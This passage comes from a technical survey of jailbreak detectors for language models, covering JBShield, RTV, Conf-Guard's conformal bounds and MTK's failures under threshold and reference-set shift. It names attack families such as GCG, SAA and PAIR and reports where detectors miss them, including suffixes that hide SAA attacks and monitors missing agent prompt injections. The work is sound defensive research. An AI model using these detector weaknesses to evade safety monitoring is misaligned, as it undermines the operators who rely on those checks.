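| In-the-wild | Prompts that users shared online | 0.83–0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
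| GCG | Adds an optimised string | 0.86–0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| SAA | Adds a template and an optimised string | 0.94–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | Uses automatically refined templates | 0.97–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite it | 0.86–0.99 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DrAttack | Splits it into parts | 0.80–0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Puzzler | Replaces it with indirect clues | 0.75–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
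| Zulu | Translates it into Zulu | 0.91–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | Encodes it | 0.93–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average F1 was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard, the best of five existing detectors. These tests were meant to contain equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts. If they did, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 0.95, but their accuracy figures are not comparable with one another. Several of the existing detectors have a published accuracy of 0.00, although a detector that never flags anything would score 0.50 on a balanced test. Those figures are consistent with the share of jailbreaks caught, and so is JBShield's 0.77 for PAIR on Llama3-8B, because an ordinary accuracy of 0.77 on a balanced test is incompatible with the published F1 of 0.86. But JBShield's accuracy of 0.55 for PAIR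 with ten calibration prompts can't be the share caught on a balanced test, because the F1 was only 0.18.

Ten prompts of each kind were enough for SAA, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64, and nearly enough for AutoDAN. These attacks change a prompt in a consistent and obvious way. PAIR produces natural-sounding prompts and needed more examples. F1 on PAIR prompts rose from 0.18 with 10 examples to 0.84 with 20.

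For in-the-wild prompts and DrAttack, more calibration examples made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is surprising because more data usually reduces overfitting. Perhaps a single direction cannot represent the variety in a larger sample. Chance may also play a part, because Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each sample size, and they acknowledge in the notes to their published code that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts. The fall to 0.66 for Puzzler is not usable evidence because the collection has only 50 Puzzler prompts, so calibrating on 50 would leave none for the test.

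A harder test used 100 in-the-wild prompts that had succeeded against all five models. After calibration on 30 of them, F1 on the other 70 ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

On some models, JBShield also flagged many harmless prompts that had an unfamiliar form. Zhang and colleagues took 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks and replaced the malicious requests with benign ones. JBShield flagged 3% to 9% of these prompts on three models, but 81% on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. They describe this as a slight decline in performance, which considerably understates it. On harmless, ordinary-looking prompts that contain toxic-sounding words, the FPR averaged 2%.

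### Attacks absent from calibration

On Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues also calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on others. F1 stayed above 0.86 in most cases, and for AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 it stayed above 0.90 whichever attack supplied the calibration prompts. This is better evidence of how the detector handles new attacks than the ETH Zürich experiment, because it keeps a whole attack family out of calibration.

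The exception was Puzzler, with an F1 below 0.2 and an accuracy of about 0.75. These two figures are also impossible on a balanced test set. If benign prompts greatly outnumbered the few Puzzler prompts, even a moderate false-positive rate could have produced such a low F1.

Transfer is plausible because only the detector's jailbreak direction changes with the attack, while its toxic direction comes from harmful and benign prompts. But apart from the in-the-wild prompts, the attacks mostly started from the same collection of harmful requests, so calibration and test shared many subjects. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests a detector called FrameShield on jailbreaks whose goals were absent from calibration. In most cases, FrameShield's performance fell only slightly.

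### What attack-specific labels add

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the main results assume the operator knows which attack to expect, because JBShield has a separate layer and direction for each. An operator who does not know could run all nine versions and flag a prompt if any of them flags it, but this would increase false alarms. If each version had an FPR of 5% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 37%. The real figure would probably be lower, since all versions can share a toxic score.

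Their alternative, RTV, needs no jailbreak examples. It uses 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts to find the direction associated with refusal at three layers. It then measures how closely each of a prompt's last five tokens aligns with that direction at each layer, which gives 15 numbers. The score is the smaller of the Mahalanobis distances to the harmless and harmful groups. RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither an ordinary request nor an undisguised harmful one.

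Derya and Sunar tested RTV, with its threshold set for a 5% FPR, on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks on Llama3-8B. Its detection rate equalled or exceeded JBShield's published accuracy on six of the nine. JBShield did better on GCG (0.98 against 0.88), PAIR (0.77 against 0.58) and especially AutoDAN (0.97 against 0.72). The comparison is only approximate, because the JBShield figures come from its original paper, which used a different test. But it suggests that attack-specific labels help most with jailbreaks whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts, where an unsupervised detector has the least signal. Derya and Sunar also found that an attacker who knows how JBShield works can often evade it.

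JBShield needs 270 labelled jailbreaks to cover all nine attacks. SALLIE used about 13,000 malicious texts for storage and validation, nearly 50 times as many, but the same set is used for every text attack, so the operator does not have to guess which one is coming. An operator who has just collected 30 examples of a new jailbreak can use them immediately with JBShield. SALLIE's results are more relevant to an operator who already has a large collection of attacks and is moving to a new model, where the detector may need only a new threshold, set on harmless prompts.

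## Guarantees from a small calibration set: conformal methods and Conf-Guard

SALLIE's thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but most of them produced a higher rate on test data. Conformal methods set a threshold that provably keeps the false-positive rate or the miss rate below a chosen level on average, however good or bad the detector is. A few dozen examples can be enough, but they must come from the same source as the inputs the detector will be used on.

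### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard procedure. The operator sets aside n safe examples that played no part in fitting the detector and scores them. A new input x with score s(x) then gets the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few safe examples look as unusual as x. The operator flags x if p(x) is at most α, the highest acceptable FPR.

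The four safe inputs in the earlier toy test scored 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.3. A new input that scores 2.0 has one safe score above it, so its p-value is 2/5. An input that scores 6.3 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/5, the lowest possible with four safe examples.

The guarantee is that a safe input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. It depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new safe input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

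The proof uses only the ranks of the n + 1 scores, sorted from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new input's p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, and a safe input is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Its p-value is at most α only if its rank is at most α(n + 1), which has a probability of at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds. The proof would work even for a detector that produced random scores, though it would catch hardly any attacks.

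With n safe examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% guarantee needs at least 99 of them. With 99, the detector flags only inputs that score above all of the safe examples. With 98, the smallest p-value is 1/99, slightly over 1%, so the detector never flags anything.

The same reasoning bounds the miss rate if the calibration examples are attacks. Suppose the operator has 19 labelled attacks and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new attack is missed only if it scores lower than all 19, and the chance of that is one in 20, or 5%. With 18 attacks the chance would be 5.3%, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% would require flagging every input.

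An operator with both safe examples and attacks gets two thresholds, one from each set. If all 19 attacks score above all 99 safe examples, any threshold in the gap controls both error rates. If the scores overlap, the operator must choose which error rate to control and accept whatever the other turns out to be.

### How far one calibration set can stray

The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show how much the realized FPR varies between calibration sets. With independent examples and no ties, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

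With 99 safe examples and a 1% target, the probability that the realized FPR exceeds r is (1 − r)⁹⁹. About 37% of calibration sets therefore give an FPR above 1%, and one in 20 gives an FPR above 3.0%. With 19 attacks and a 5% target, one set in 20 gives a miss rate above 14.6%.

The following ranges, calculated from the Beta distribution, cover the middle 90% of calibration sets. They apply to the FPR when the calibration examples are safe and to the miss rate when the examples are attacks.

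| Target rate | Calibration examples | Range of the realized rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 5% | 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 5% | 199 | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| 5% | 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 999 | 0.5% to 1.6% |

The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so a 1% target takes five times as many examples as a 5% target to reach the same relative precision.

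An operator may prefer a bound that holds for most individual calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%, the operator needs 299 safe examples instead of 99, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 59 attacks instead of 19. Bates and colleagues also derive corrected p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 safe examples and a share of 90%, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs at a given threshold.

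When attacks are rare, the operator may care more about what share of the flagged inputs are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of m new inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms stays below α even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. But the procedure can require many safe calibration examples. To flag 100 of 100,000 prompts with at most 10% false alarms, it needs p-values of 0.0001 or lower, which are impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples.

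### Conf-Guard: a bound on missed jailbreaks

Some attackers spread a jailbreak over several messages, each of which looks fairly harmless. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal calibration to these multi-turn attacks. The system scores each turn and stops the conversation when a score crosses a threshold. In its main setting, it checks each response after the model writes it but before the user sees it.

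The calibration data are malicious conversations with a label on every response that shows whether the jailbreak succeeded. Conf-Guard must stop a conversation no later than the first jailbroken response. All that matters for calibration is the most suspicious score up to that point. If a conversation's turns score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with higher scores more suspicious, and the second response is the first jailbroken one, then the relevant score is 0.5. The 0.9 comes too late. (The published scores run the other way, with low values suspicious.)

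Conf-Guard uses the ranking argument to set a threshold on the single number computed for each conversation. To guarantee a success rate γ, it picks the least strict threshold that stops at least γ(n + 1) of the n calibration conversations in time. With 416 conversations and γ = 95%, it has to stop at least 397 of them. A new malicious conversation from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of ending before the user sees a jailbroken response. Attacks that the language model itself refuses count as successes for Conf-Guard.

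The bound applies to each conversation separately. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also does not limit false alarms, since a system that stops every conversation immediately would satisfy it. Its practical value therefore depends on the score.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem build their scores from an existing guard model's probability of a jailbreak and an unsupervised anomaly score. The anomaly score is the average distance between a response's embedding and its five nearest neighbours in a reference set of benign turns. Conf-Guard can add the two together, use one alone, or calibrate a separate threshold for each. With separate thresholds, it can stop the conversation when either score crosses its threshold or only when both do. Requiring both makes a miss more likely, so each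 threshold must then be calibrated to 97.5% to guarantee 95% overall.

The researchers tested six datasets. In four, one language model played the attacker, using 13 strategies on ten topics, and another played the assistant. In the "HC" (high-compliance) versions, the assistant was told to comply with harmful requests on the last turn. The other two datasets, called SA-WC, combined attacks written by people with ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting, they found no violation of the guarantee, as the theorem predicts when calibration and test conversations come from the same source.

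The miss rates at a fixed FPR are more informative. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the system stopped 5% of benign conversations. The final column is for the version of Conf-Guard that did best on a validation set.

| Dataset | Best guard model alone | Anomaly score alone | Selected Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.6 | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini-HC | 13.0 | 30.8 | 12.5 |
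| GPT | 5.8 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-HC | 3.8 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| SA-WC | 31.4 | – | 19.8 |
| SA-WC-HC | 56.2 | – | 47.2 |

The anomaly score did rather well on GPT-HC, given that labelled attacks were used only to set its threshold. It missed the same share of attacks as the guard model Qwen3Guard, and about a third as many as Llama Guard, which missed 28.4%. But it missed more than twice as many as WildGuard, the best guard model. It did much worse on the Gemini datasets.

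Combining the scores hardly changed the result on the generated conversations. Each of those test sets has 208 attacks, so the selected version differed from the best guard model by only one to four conversations. It also used a separate validation set with another 416 labelled attacks. The improvement was larger on SA-WC, but the WildChat responses apparently came from ChatGPT, while Gemini wrote the responses to the attacks, so the anomaly score could have partly reflected which chatbot wrote the responses.

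Guaranteeing a low miss rate can require stopping many benign conversations. On SA-WC-HC, the best published version of Conf-Guard missed 19% of attacks even when it stopped 15% of benign conversations, so a 5% bound on misses would mean interrupting a still larger share of ordinary users. On GPT-HC, however, the selected version missed under 5% of attacks while stopping 5% of benign conversations.

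### Five to 100 malicious conversations

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested how little calibration data Conf-Guard needs by repeating the calibration on Gemini-HC with 5 to 100 malicious conversations, in steps of five. The guarantee held at every size, and the results with 60 conversations were close to those with all 416. They also recalibrated on 200 random subsets of each size. The spread of the realized miss rates narrowed as the subsets grew and quickly levelled off.

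The Conf-Guard paper concludes that a moderate number of malicious conversations is enough. That is reasonable for a loose target but less so for a strict one, because the miss rate follows a Beta distribution that is wide for small calibration sets. With 60 conversations and a 5% target, 95% of calibration sets give a miss rate between 1.0% and 11.5%. With 100, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%. With 15 or fewer, Conf-Guard can meet the target only trivially, by stopping every conversation immediately.

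In another test, the researchers calibrated on ten of the 13 attack strategies and tested on the other three, including Crescendo, which escalates gradually. The guarantee still held in most cases but failed in some, for example with Llama Prompt Guard 2 as the guard model. The difference between calibration and test attacks was fairly mild, since the same language model wrote all of them on the same ten topics.

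Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem argue that exchangeability is a realistic assumption because a developer could pay randomly chosen groups, called red teams, to attack the model and produce the calibration data. This would make the red teams' conversations exchangeable with one another but not with those of real attackers, who can watch which conversations the system stops and change their approach.

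### Adding labelled outliers without losing the false-alarm guarantee

Conf-Guard uses labelled attacks to set the threshold. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) uses labelled outliers to improve the ranking and still uses safe examples to control false alarms.

The simplest way to do this is to train an ordinary classifier on safe examples and outliers, then rank its scores against held-out safe examples. The FPR guarantee still holds, but the classifier may detect little if outliers are scarce. Liang, Sesia and Sun instead fit one detector to safe examples and another to the outliers. The first gives the usual p-value p₀(x), which is small if x looks unlike the safe data. The second gives p₁(x), which is small if x looks unlike the known outliers. They combine the two as

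r(x) = p₀(x) / p₁(x)

Suppose two inputs both have p₀ = 0.04. One resembles the known outliers and has p₁ = 0.8, so its ratio p₀/p₁ is 0.05. The other has p₁ = 0.05, so its ratio is 0.8. The first is much more suspicious, although both look equally unusual when compared with the safe data alone.

The ratio is not itself a valid p-value, because p₀ and p₁ depend on the same input. The method therefore computes the ratio for every safe calibration example too, and ranks the new input among them:

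p(x) = (1 + number of safe calibration examples with a ratio of at most r(x)) / (n + 1)

This restores the guarantee, since a new safe input is again equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The FPR bound holds whether or not the known outliers resemble future ones, but the method detects more only if they do. An attack unlike both the safe data and the known outliers gets a small p₁, which raises its ratio and can cause the method to miss it, much as labels on one side moved the boundary in the earlier two-dimensional example.

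Liang, Sesia and Sun find that, for large samples and under some further assumptions, the extra information helps roughly when the average p₁ among safe inputs is below 1/log(n₁ + 1), where n₁ is the number of labelled outliers. With 50 outliers, this threshold is about 0.25. The average would be 0.5 if p₁ carried no information.

The labels can also guide the choice of detector, including whether to reverse its scores. The FPR guarantee still holds as long as the selection rule treats the new input exactly like the safe calibration examples. Other rules can break it. In a simulation with up to 100 detectors, picking the one that flagged the most test inputs pushed the FPR above its 10% target.

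In their main image experiment, Liang, Sesia and Sun used hamsters and guinea pigs as the normal data and eight other animals as outliers. They compared their combined method with the best of six one-class detectors and the best of six classifiers, each chosen with knowledge of the test results. One-class detectors did relatively well when there were few labelled outliers, and classifiers did poorly when normal images greatly outnumbered outliers. The combined method often came close to the better of the two and sometimes beat both, while keeping the false discovery rate below its 10% target. It did less well on two medical datasets, where the best classifier detected more outliers. The image experiment drew its labelled and test outliers from the same eight species, so it did not test detection of new kinds of outliers.

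### Which guarantee fails, and what can repair it

New jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful behaviour can raise the miss rate above its bound without changing the FPR. Harmless inputs from an unfamiliar domain affect only the FPR and can push it above its bound, as happened with the 5% thresholds in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

If the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new safe inputs is d, the average FPR can be as high as α + d. For example, if 90% of the calibration examples are coding requests and 10% are requests for poems, but later traffic is half of each, the distance is 0.4 and the bound on the average FPR rises from 5% to 45%.

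Reweighting the calibration data can give a better bound. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem mention two existing approaches that they leave for future work, one by Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) and one by Barber and colleagues (2023). Tibshirani and colleagues weight each example by how much more common its kind has become since calibration. Here a poem request gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a coding request 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted p-value is

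p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration examples with scores at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples)

With 100 calibration examples in these proportions, the total weight is 100, so a new poem request that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 5/105, or 4.8%. A detector with a 1% target would need about 495 calibration examples before it could flag such a request.

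Weighting assumes that the operator knows the weights or can estimate them well from unlabelled traffic, which may itself contain attacks. It also assumes that requests of each kind have stayed the same and that every new kind appears in the calibration data. If that data contains no poem requests, reweighting it cannot show how poems score. Barber and colleagues' approach uses weights fixed in advance, such as lower weights for older data. The operator doesn't need to know exactly how the traffic has changed, but the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change, so the operator has to assume a limit on that size.

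A simpler fix is to calibrate each kind of request separately. The bounds then hold even if the mix of requests changes, as long as the operator can tell the kinds apart and has enough examples of each (at least 99 for a 1% FPR).

The same idea can keep a bound on the miss rate valid when known attacks become more or less common. The operator calibrates a threshold for each attack family and uses the lowest. At a 5% miss rate, this would take at least 19 examples per family, or 171 for the nine attacks in the JBShield tests. Neither reweighting nor separate calibration can cover a new attack family until the operator has labelled examples from it, and a useful 5% bound would again need at least 19.

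## Thresholds and reference prompts that do not match deployment: a test of jailbreak detectors

A conformal guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and later inputs are exchangeable. Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors when the two came from different sources. In one experiment, they set thresholds using curated harmless prompts and measured the false-positive rate on prompts from real users. In another, they changed the harmful prompts that a detector compares with each new input. Both changes had large effects that were mostly not visible in average AUROCs.

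### Five detectors and twelve attacks

Four of the detectors use signals from inside the language model:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and harmful prompts.
- A linear probe learns from the same stored prompts as MTK.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a direction associated with refusals such as "I cannot".

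The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a simple baseline that measures how unpredictable the text is, one stretch at a time.

The researchers ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They used the official version of GradSafe on Llama-2 and adapted it for the other models. They also had to adapt HiddenDetect. Poor results for these two may partly reflect the adaptation.

Seven of the twelve attack families also appeared in the JBShield tests, including SAA, GCG and Zulu. The other five are TAP, in which one language model refines prompts for use against another; a mixed collection called JailJudge; and three versions of PAP, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors, so the tests leave out the harder case of attackers who know which detector they face and adapt to it.

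### How MTK scores a prompt

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector designed to catch jailbreaks without training on any. It stores the activations of 800 benign prompts and 800 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak added.

At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt. It then finds the k nearest benign prompts, with k = 10, and averages their positions in the list. Tehabsim and colleagues write this average rank as

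r_ℓ(p) = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest stored prompts, in order, are benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful and benign. The benign prompts are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so the average rank is 3.33. If the three nearest prompts had all been benign, it would have been 2, the lowest possible value.

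This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest learns from benign prompts which lists of ranks are normal, then flags unusual ones. This last step is unsupervised, but the ranks depend on 800 labelled harmful prompts.

Zhang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks on the same four models. On Llama-2, they also varied the number of stored prompts. The average AUROC over three attacks was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800, and 0.906 with 1,600.

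### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on harmless prompts that real users had typed to a chatbot, taken from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Realized FPR on ToxicChat, range over four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
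| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

In 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, the realized false positive rate (FPR) was above 9%, which is higher than chance would usually produce with 200 calibration prompts. MTK also had a lower FPR when its threshold came from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the main problem was the source of the prompts.

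The FPRs of MTK and the probe were too high partly because 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts came from Dolly, as did the calibration prompts. The two sets didn't overlap, but the calibration prompts were similar enough to the reference prompts to get low scores, which made the threshold too low for other text. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and its FPR was also too high. Real users' prompts also differ from curated instructions.

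The low thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, the probe's mean TPR over the twelve families was 0.954 with the Dolly threshold and 0.705 with the ToxicChat threshold. On Vicuna, the corresponding means were 0.765 and 0.403.

MTK's published results show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues reported that it caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% FPR, with Dolly prompts as the benign data. Tehabsim and colleagues came close, catching 39 of 42 prompts made with a version of GCG. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK caught only 18 of the same 42. Zhang and colleagues also reported a 2% FPR on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, but a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench.

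WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs used in the Conf-Guard tests, gave similar results. The Dolly thresholds produced an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred better, but not perfectly, between WildChat and ToxicChat. Real traffic is therefore a better source of calibration data than curated instructions, but traffic from one service may still give the wrong threshold for another.

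A threshold can also become wrong when the prompts stay the same and the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a linear probe and its 1% threshold fixed while updating the language model. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking the ranking would not have revealed the problem. For the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim report that resetting the threshold with stored benign prompts and no new labels brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

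### What a correct threshold misses

After Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its realized FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK now missed most attacks in several families. Each cell in the table gives MTK's AUROC, then its TPR at the new threshold.

| Language model | SAA | Zulu | AutoDAN | DrAttack | PAIR | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
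| Llama-2 | 0.942 / 0.114 | 0.902 / 0.034 | 0.969 / 0.936 | 0.922 / 0.584 | 0.936 / 0.768 | 0.935 / 0.570 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 / 0.002 | 0.975 / 0.752 | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.960 / 0.862 | 0.956 / 0.828 | 0.962 / 0.742 |
| Mistral | 0.981 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.688 | 0.925 / 0.108 | 0.928 / 0.124 | 0.977 / 0.906 | 0.943 / 0.608 |
| Vicuna | 0.850 / 0.026 | 0.866 / 0.108 | 0.961 / 0.744 | 0.957 / 0.788 | 0.939 / 0.726 | 0.912 / 0.554 |

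AUROC predicted these misses poorly. It was almost the same for DrAttack on Llama-2 (0.922) and AutoDAN on Mistral (0.925), but MTK caught 58% of the DrAttack prompts and 11% of the AutoDAN prompts.

SAA on Llama-2 is a real example of an operating-point failure. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%, a difference of 27 versus 38 false alarms on the test's 500 harmless prompts. Nearly all the SAA prompts scored in a narrow band just below the threshold for the 5.4% FPR.

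A calibration set of 200 prompts could easily miss its target by that much by chance, so one operator could detect almost all SAA prompts while another, following the same procedure, detects almost none. An operator can't learn from safe prompts that a slightly lower threshold would catch this attack, but could probably learn it from as few as ten labelled SAA prompts, because their scores are so alike.

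The scores were alike partly because the published SAA prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffix, the string of text at the end. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the SAA template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. MTK still detected only 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it detected 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only 6.7% on Vicuna. The suffix therefore prevented MTK from detecting most of the attacks on the two Llama models. Tehabsim and colleagues did not optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so some of these prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks.

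Windowed perplexity detected all the original SAA prompts on three of the models, even at a 1% target, because the suffix is very unusual text. Its mean TPR over all twelve families was only 0.121 to 0.252 at the 5% target, so it is useful mainly alongside another detector.

Other misses were ranking failures. On Llama-3, the probe's AUROC for SAA was 0.586. HiddenDetect's was 0.090, so it scored most SAA prompts lower than most harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which tests probes on models that process images and text, shows that recalibration cannot repair this kind of failure. When the probes were applied to a new benchmark, their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Resetting the threshold brought the FPR close to 5%, but recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised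 recall only to between 6.9% and 14.8%, whereas probes trained on the new benchmark reached 34.4% to 88.9%.

A monitor can perform poorly at its chosen threshold, and that threshold can also transfer badly to new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on agents that encounter malicious instructions while using tools. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 successful attacks at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. Two others had thresholds set for a 10% rate, but their false alarm rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%.

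### Changing the harmful reference prompts

Recalibration changes only the threshold, but MTK's reference prompts also affect how it ranks inputs. Zhang and colleagues had checked this on Llama-2 by using reference prompts from different collections. With harmful prompts from SafeRLHF, the AUROC was 0.929 when the benign prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. They considered MTK robust to the choice, with an average AUROC of 0.880 over the combinations they tried, but an average doesn't show whether a particular attack has become undetectable.

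Tehabsim and colleagues first ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determine the reference prompts, the test prompts and the random splits in the isolation forest. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0 to 1, even when they changed only the reference prompts. The median over the 50 seeds was 0.303, so the perfect detection in the table above was a favourable result.

The seeds supplied with MTK's code performed unusually well, ranking first by mean AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose these seeds, but an operator who samples a new reference set should expect somewhat worse performance.

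In a more controlled experiment, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the form of SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test, then retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful requests. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA and then the mean TPR for the other eleven families, averaged over three reference sets.

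| Replacement prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.011 / 0.563 |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.009 / 0.559 |
| SAA-like | 0.706 / 0.564 | 1.000 / 0.727 | 0.324 / 0.095 | 1.000 / 0.492 |
| SAA-like, shuffled | 0.670 / 0.570 | 1.000 / 0.728 | 0.339 / 0.120 | 1.000 / 0.447 |
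| SAA-like, random | 0.376 / 0.586 | 1.000 / 0.762 | 0.000 / 0.138 | 1.000 / 0.421 |

On Llama-3, the SAA-like prompts raised detection of SAA from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean detection of the other families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Vicuna showed a similar trade-off. On Llama-2, SAA detection rose with no loss elsewhere compared with the control.

On Mistral, the replacements lowered detection of SAA and reduced the mean for the other families from 0.472 to between 0.095 and 0.138. The control lowered that mean only to 0.417, so most of the drop came from the SAA-like prompts themselves.

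These losses resemble the relative scoring bias that Ye and colleagues found when they trained on one kind of anomaly. Here too, an overall average can hide them. The mean TPR on Llama-3 over all twelve families rose from 0.72 to 0.75, even though detection of the other eleven families worsened on average.

The way MTK calculates its ranks helps explain the gains. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer harmful prompts ahead of their nearest benign neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did, so they looked too benign. The isolation forest scored this as fairly unusual, but some real users' prompts are even more unusual. Once the reference set contained SAA-like prompts labelled as harmful, new SAA prompts would have had harmful neighbours, which would have raised their ranks. On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more harmful neighbours than benign prompts did, so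 there was less to gain. None of this explains why detection of the other families collapsed.

Three of the harmful reference prompts in the Llama-2 set contained formatting errors and often ranked close to SAA attacks. Across 50 reference sets, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of such errors (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary ones lowered it. Part of the detector's apparent ability to recognise SAA therefore came from mistakes in its data, although these mistakes had little effect on TPR at the 5% threshold.

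### MTK and a probe with the same labels

Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a probe trained on the same 1,600 labelled prompts that MTK used for reference. The probe is a logistic regression on activations at one layer, which they chose by cross-validation on those prompts. Neither detector had any jailbreaks in its reference or training data, so all twelve test families were new to both. Chen and colleagues did not compare their calibrated detector with a probe trained on the same labelled sample.

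Each cell gives the result for MTK and then the probe, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Language model | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 1% target | Mean TPR, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 / 0.950 | 0.125 / 0.363 | 0.570 / 0.705 |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 / 0.938 | 0.174 / 0.416 | 0.742 / 0.683 |
| Mistral | 0.943 / 0.881 | 0.160 / 0.286 | 0.608 / 0.506 |
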